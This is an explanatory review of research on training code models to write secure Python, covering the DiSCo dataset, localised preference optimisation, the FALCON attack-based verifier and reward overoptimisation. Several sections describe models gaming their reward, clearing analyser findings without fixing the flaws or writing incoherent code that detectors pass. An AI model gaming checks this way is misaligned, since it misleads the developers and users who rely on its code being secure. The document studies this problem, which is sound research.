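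GPT-4o wrote DiSCo, a dataset of 9,987 pairs of Python programs covering 431 CWE categories. Each pair has an insecure program, a secure version with as few changes as possible, and an explanation of the flaw. CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. GPT-4o then revised the programs using these findings, which reduced the share to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but the code became needlessly complicated and models trained on it did worse.

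A standard text-comparison tool then marks the tokens that appear in only one version of each pair. In the directory listing, it would mark `shell=True` in the insecure version and the square brackets in the secure one, but not the function's name. On average it marked 15.6% of the tokens in insecure programs and 26.1% in secure ones.

These marks cover more than the security fix. In a published example, the insecure program downloads a web page without verifying the server's identity. The secure version restores that check and also adds a time limit and error handling. Training treats all the new tokens as security-related.

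The training objective in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* compares the marked tokens:

Δ = *β* × *S*⁺/*n*⁺ − *β* × *S*⁻/*n*⁻

loss = −log σ(Δ − *γ*) − *α* × *U*

*S*⁺ is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the marked tokens of the secure program, and *n*⁺ is the program's total length in tokens. *S*⁻ and *n*⁻ are the same quantities for the insecure program. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *U* is the sum of the log-probabilities of all other tokens in the secure answer. The researchers set *β* to 10, *γ* to 5.4 and *α* to 0.05.

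Suppose both programs have 20 tokens and the model is currently more likely to write the insecure one, with *S*⁺ = −6 and *S*⁻ = −3. Then Δ is −1.5, and the first part of the loss is 6.9. If training changes the sums to −1 and −15, Δ rises to 7 and that part falls to 0.18. The last term encourages the model to keep writing the rest of the program properly.

Saqib and colleagues trained four models, first using supervised fine-tuning on DiSCo to teach each one to describe the likely flaw before writing the code. In the table, "insecure" is the share of valid programs with at least one CodeQL or Bandit finding on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks. "Functional" is the share of programs that pass the unit tests on a different set, HumanEval-X. LPO stands for localised preference optimisation.

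| Model | Insecure: original | Fine-tuned | With LPO | Functional: original | Fine-tuned | With LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.0% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 15.6% | 30.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

Localisation made a large difference. SimPO, the standard method on which LPO builds, uses every token in both programs. After SimPO, 32.0% of StarCoder2's output was insecure, no better than after fine-tuning alone, compared with 11.4% after LPO. Both methods used the same pairs, so this is better evidence for localisation than SRCode provides.

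Localisation also needs safeguards to keep the code functional. Without the last term of the loss, StarCoder2's insecure share fell further, to 8.0%, but its functional rate dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%. Saqib and colleagues found that models trained this way produce incoherent code in which the analysers detect no flaws. Without the written explanations, the functional rate was only 18.8%.

All four LPO models scored higher on functionality than the original models, but most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning stage. On a second set of programming tasks, LPO lowered every model's functional rate by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points compared with fine-tuning alone. Mistral lost 8.4 points on HumanEval-X. Some of the errors came from models adding complicated code to improve security.

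The improvement extends to flaws that were missing from the training data. When the researchers removed every CWE category that appears in two of their test sets and retrained StarCoder2, 16.6% of its code on SecurityEval was insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on the full data and 56.3% for the original model.

Command injection was one of the two most frequent types of finding in StarCoder2's original code, and LPO substantially reduced these findings. But Bandit also counts exec and safe argument lists in this category, so how much dangerous shell calls decreased is unknown.

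All these security figures come from CodeQL and Bandit, which also guided the revision of the training data. The tests of whether programs worked used other tasks, so the share of programs that were both functional and secure is unknown. Quan and colleagues measured that share for models trained with DiSCo, but in C and C++. It fell from 28.9% to 23.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which may only mean that what the model learned from Python does not transfer to those languages.

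## When the reward rises and security does not

A rising score may not mean better security when the tool that supplies the reward also grades the trained model, as in the ReaL experiments. Researchers call it reward overoptimisation when training keeps raising the measured reward but the quality that reward stands for stops improving or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition that includes only cases in which the true quality falls.

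### Overoptimisation in general

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of how reward and true quality diverge, using ordinary text answers instead of code. The true quality of these answers is how much people prefer them. Human judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then trained a policy to score well with a small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

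The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. During reinforcement learning, the large model's score *R* followed this formula:

*R* = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes the damage that builds up later. With natural logarithms, the score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β means a later and higher peak. In these experiments, α was about the same across the different sizes of small reward models, and only β changed. Larger reward models and more training data both led to better true scores.

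Random error does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's score were the true score plus independent noise, then under fairly mild assumptions the true score would rise more slowly than the measured one but would never fall. A fall suggests errors that training can exploit. An analyser's errors are of this kind because they recur whenever the same code does.

### The same effect with a detector

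A detector gives the same reward to a program whose flaw the model has repaired and to a program whose flaw the detector cannot recognise. Training reinforces whichever of the two the model happens to write. Suppose that a model writes 100 working programs before training, with these results:

| | Finding | No finding |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40 | 5 |
| Vulnerable | 40 | 15 |

If training eliminates the flagged programs and leaves the mix of unflagged ones unchanged, 5 in every 20 programs will be safe. The share of programs without findings will rise from 20% to 100%, but the true secure rate will fall from 45% to 25%. If the detector had no false alarms but still missed the same 15 vulnerable programs, all 45 safe programs would be unflagged and the secure rate would rise to 75%.

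Lunghi and colleagues found a similar gap without any training. Models that were shown security findings cleared the findings far more reliably than they fixed the underlying flaws. Tessa and colleagues ask whether the gains reported across the field come from real reasoning about security or only from masking vulnerabilities. Answering that requires a test that played no part in the reward.

### Running the program and attacking it

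Developers routinely reward a model for code that passes functional tests, but security is harder to test this way. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), running code often provides little or no reliable signal for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. A functional test checks for a known right answer, but a security flaw may appear only on one unusual input and may not cause an error.

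*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang et al., October 2026) presents FALCON, which attacks the generated program and judges what it does. A language model called the attacker reads the task and the code, then writes five to ten short scripts, called probes, for each function under test. Each probe calls the function with a hostile input. FALCON runs the probe in a sandbox and records the return value, any errors, and the chain of function calls. It also intercepts attempts to start another program or use the network, so it can record a dangerous command without running it.

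For the directory listing, a probe might supply a folder name containing a semicolon and a second command with a unique marker. The shell version puts this text into a command string, so the marker becomes part of a new command and FALCON's command injection rule matches. The argument-list version keeps the same text as a single argument to `ls`, so the rule should not match. A program that calls `eval("2 + 3")` would also pass because no input reaches the call, although Bandit flags it.

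FALCON can also catch some missing safeguards. If the task specifies who may use a record, a probe can request it as a user who isn't allowed to and check whether the program returns it. This works even if no line of code looks suspicious.

In FALCON, the attacker only has to find a revealing input, and a separate component, the verifier, judges the outcome. The attacker is not allowed to specify the correct result, which language models often get wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to tighten coding tasks rejected the reference solution.

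### Checking who caused the behaviour

A probe is a program, and it can produce the behaviour it is supposed to detect. It might define its own function with the same name as the one under test and attack that instead, or it might open a secret file itself, print the contents and report a leak. In both cases a secure program would appear vulnerable.

FALCON therefore applies 12 checks. Nine examine the probe before it runs and reject it if, for example, it replaces the function under test or prints a secret that it read itself. The other three examine the record afterwards to confirm that the probe called the function and that the suspicious event happened inside that call. FALCON discards any probe that fails a check, and its result counts neither for nor against the program.

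On SusVibes, the collection of tasks set in real projects, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, mostly through the checks on the record. The pre-run checks are more reliable for Python, where FALCON uses the syntax tree, than for other languages, where it matches text patterns and can miss an unusual replacement.

### Why only fixed rules can lower the reward

The verifier has up to three stages. It first checks whether the program crashed with a memory error. It then applies 21 fixed rules that cover 33 CWE numbers, including those for command injection and `eval` injection. The rule for `eval`, for instance, requires evidence that injected code ran or that the program returned its result. If neither stage can decide, a language model reads the record and gives a verdict without seeing the source code.

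During training, Le and colleagues leave out the language model. The security reward is 0 if a valid probe triggers a crash or one of the fixed rules, and 1 otherwise. False alarms would repeatedly penalise correct code and could push the policy towards overcautious programs that work less well. However, a vulnerable program also receives a security reward of 1 whenever the probes fail to expose it or the evidence is unclear. An empty program receives the same security reward, but unit tests supply the other half of the total reward.

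Fixed rules are also consistent. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities, with a reward based on the type and location of the crash. Its developers rejected a language model as judge because the verdicts on the same input varied between runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes training in which a judge model inspected code that had passed its tests and gave it a score of zero if it flagged it as cheating.

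### How accurate the verdicts are

Le and colleagues tested the verifier on programs by three GPT-5 models, comparing its verdicts with the results of CWEval's own security tests. They also tested CodeQL and several language models. The table's last column is recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is how much more reward safe code would receive on average than vulnerable code.

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference |
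|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON's first two stages, reading the record | 97.4% | 2.3% | 95 points |
| GPT-5.2, reading the record | 99.8% | 23.9% | 76 points |
| GPT-5.2, reading the source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 22 points |
| CodeQL, reading the source code | 33.6% | 18.0% | 16 points |

CodeQL was right 56.7% of the time. Its recall is almost the same as the 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured with human reviewers, though it raised more false alarms here. GPT-5.2 did far better when judging what a program had done than when working this out from the code.

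The comparison favours FALCON, because its rules were given the record of an attack that CWEval's designers had already written, while CodeQL had to find the flaw without that help. The 97.4% therefore measures how well the rules interpret an attack, not how often FALCON finds one.

The share of tasks in which flaws are found depends on the attacking model and the number of attempts. When GPT-5.4 wrote one probe per task against its own code, it exposed an apparent flaw in 20% of CWEval's tasks. This rose to 40% when the researchers requested 10 to 20 probes per task. The smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B, as the attacker, reached only 17%. Some of these detections may be false alarms, and the number of flaws that every attacker missed is unknown.

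### Repairs guided by four signals

Before using FALCON in training, Le and colleagues tested it as feedback for a model that revises its own code. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for CWEval's 119 tasks and had up to five rounds to improve them. The researchers compared four sources of feedback: FALCON, CodeQL, a language model that reads the code, and an attacker that writes complete tests with expected results. They then used CWEval's hidden tests to measure the joint rate.

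| Feedback | Change in its own secure rate | Change in joint rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Attacker's tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the joint rate rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The last two signals showed clear progress that the hidden tests did not confirm. CodeQL's feedback led to a real gain slightly larger than the one CodeQL measured, so it was a weak guide here but not misleading.

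The language model's feedback worked better in some programming languages than in others. On the 25 Python tasks, it raised the joint rate from 64% to 88%, almost as much as FALCON's feedback, which raised it to 92%. Losses in C++ and Go cancelled out this gain in the average. With so few tasks per language, the individual figures are uncertain, but they are a reason not to dismiss language-model judges for Python.

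FALCON's gains were much smaller in real projects. On SusVibes, Le and colleagues added it to three coding agents, each with four models. Averaged over the agents, the share of tasks that met the security criteria rose by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the model. With FALCON, about 75% to 83% of the tasks still failed the security criteria. The share that met the functional criteria rose slightly for every model.

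### Six rewards compared

Le and colleagues tested overoptimisation directly in the training experiment. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder at 3 and 7 billion parameters on SecCodePLT+, ReaL's extended version of the SecCodePLT tasks. Half of each program's reward came from unit tests and half from a security score. The runs differed only in the source of the security score, which was ReaL's detector, SecCodePRM (the learned model that scores code step by step), FALCON, or an average of two of these. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

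They used the benchmark's own functional and security tests for the final grade on the 164 held-out tasks. The table gives the joint rates.

| Security score | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL's detector | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| ReaL's detector and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and ReaL's detector | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

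Every policy steadily raised the reward it was trained on. At 3B, however, the joint rate eventually declined for the models trained with ReaL's detector alone or SecCodePRM alone, while their rewards were still rising. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern with text. At 7B, the models trained with these two rewards also did worse than FALCON, by 11.6 and 14.2 percentage points, but the decline was clearest at 3B.

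Adding FALCON to either of the other rewards helped at both sizes. The detectors therefore contributed something FALCON's attacks did not, possibly because they can detect flaws that the attacks did not trigger. Combining the two detectors without FALCON did not improve on ReaL's detector alone.

In apparent contrast to that last result, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that several reward models can be safer than one, but it combined the scores conservatively. Le and colleagues averaged the scores, so a program that satisfies only one of the two detectors still receives part of the security reward.

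### Whether the detector's reward still helped

ReaL's detector may still have been useful, even though ReaL lost to FALCON. Judging that requires the untrained models' scores on the same tests, which Le and colleagues do not list. ReaL's original experiments provide a substitute, because they used the same split of the same tasks. In those experiments, Yao and colleagues measured a joint rate of 11.0% for the untrained models at both sizes, but they used their own detector to judge security.

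The functional rates are more useful here because they do not depend on the detector. Before training, 28.1% of the 3B model's programs and 29.9% of the 7B model's programs worked. A joint rate cannot exceed the functional rate, however security is judged. So if both studies used the same starting models and functional tests, the untrained models' joint rates on the hidden tests were at most 28.1% and 29.9%.

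Training with ReaL's detector ended well above these limits, at 38.8% and 57.1%, so it improved both models despite the late decline at 3B. SecCodePRM also clearly improved the 7B model. At 3B, it ended at 29.5%, only about two tasks above the limit, though the true starting point was probably lower than the limit.

The unit tests may account for much of the improvement. When Yao and colleagues trained the same models on unit tests alone, the functional rate rose to 76.8% at 3B and 78.0% at 7B. Many of those extra working programs could have been secure by chance, which would raise the joint rate without any security reward. Le and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that FALCON makes a better security reward than ReaL's detector, but it cannot show how much the detector added to the unit tests because it did not include a version trained on unit tests alone.

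### Attacks that never change

Writing new attacks for every program would have slowed training down, so Le and colleagues prepared the attacks in advance. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read the untrained models' solutions to each training task and wrote a set of attacks. The researchers then used the same attacks to test the models throughout 50 passes over the tasks.

A policy could learn to withstand these attacks and remain vulnerable to others. *P2Patch* (2026) points out, in discussing vulnerability repair, that one successful attack demonstrates one failure and does not cover every similar input or route into the program. The probes were also written for the flaws of the untrained models, so they may miss new flaws that appear during training. Le and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest renewing the probes periodically.

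The results on held-out tasks show that the policies learned more than the answers to specific probes, but they do not rule out overoptimisation of FALCON itself in a longer run or with a stronger policy. The tasks were also very small. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that SecCodePLT's tasks call for about eight lines of code on average, compared with 175 for SusVibes. The researchers who designed FALCON also ran the comparison between it and its two competitors, including the retraining with those competitors.

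### Why ReaL's experiment favoured the detector

Yao and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, ReaL's detector was a better reward than security unit tests, which also run the program. The table compares the joint rates from the two studies, on the same 164 tasks:

| | Yao and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from running the program | Benchmark's security tests | FALCON's attacks |
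| Judge of security at the end | ReaL's detector | Benchmark's security tests |
| 3B, detector as reward | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 3B, running the program as reward | 24.4% | 49.3% |
| 7B, detector as reward | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| 7B, running the program as reward | 31.7% | 68.7% |

The most obvious difference between the studies is the judge. In the first study, the detector was also the judge, whereas in the second the judge ran the programs, as FALCON does, but with tests that the attacker never saw. Le and colleagues' design is fairer because none of the rewards it compared came from the final judge. The detector's own results also worsened much more with the change of judge at 3B than at 7B, although the two studies used different models and training algorithms.

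The tests run during training also differed. SecCodePLT's security tests check for specific vulnerabilities, according to *aiXamine* (2025), whereas FALCON tries several attacks on each function and applies general rules to the results. A poor result with one set of tests is therefore only weak evidence against the general approach of running programs to test their security.

The choice of judge cannot explain why the models trained with ReaL's detector also wrote more working programs. Poor security tests might explain this if they reject sound code. Such problems do occur. Five security experts examined the tests in CVE-Factory, a different collection, for the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They found that many checked the program's text instead of its behaviour, and rewrote them all.

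If SecCodePLT's security tests have similar faults, that could explain why they made a poor reward for ReaL. It would also make them a less reliable measure of FALCON's training results. The repair results on CWEval would not be affected, because they come from other tests.
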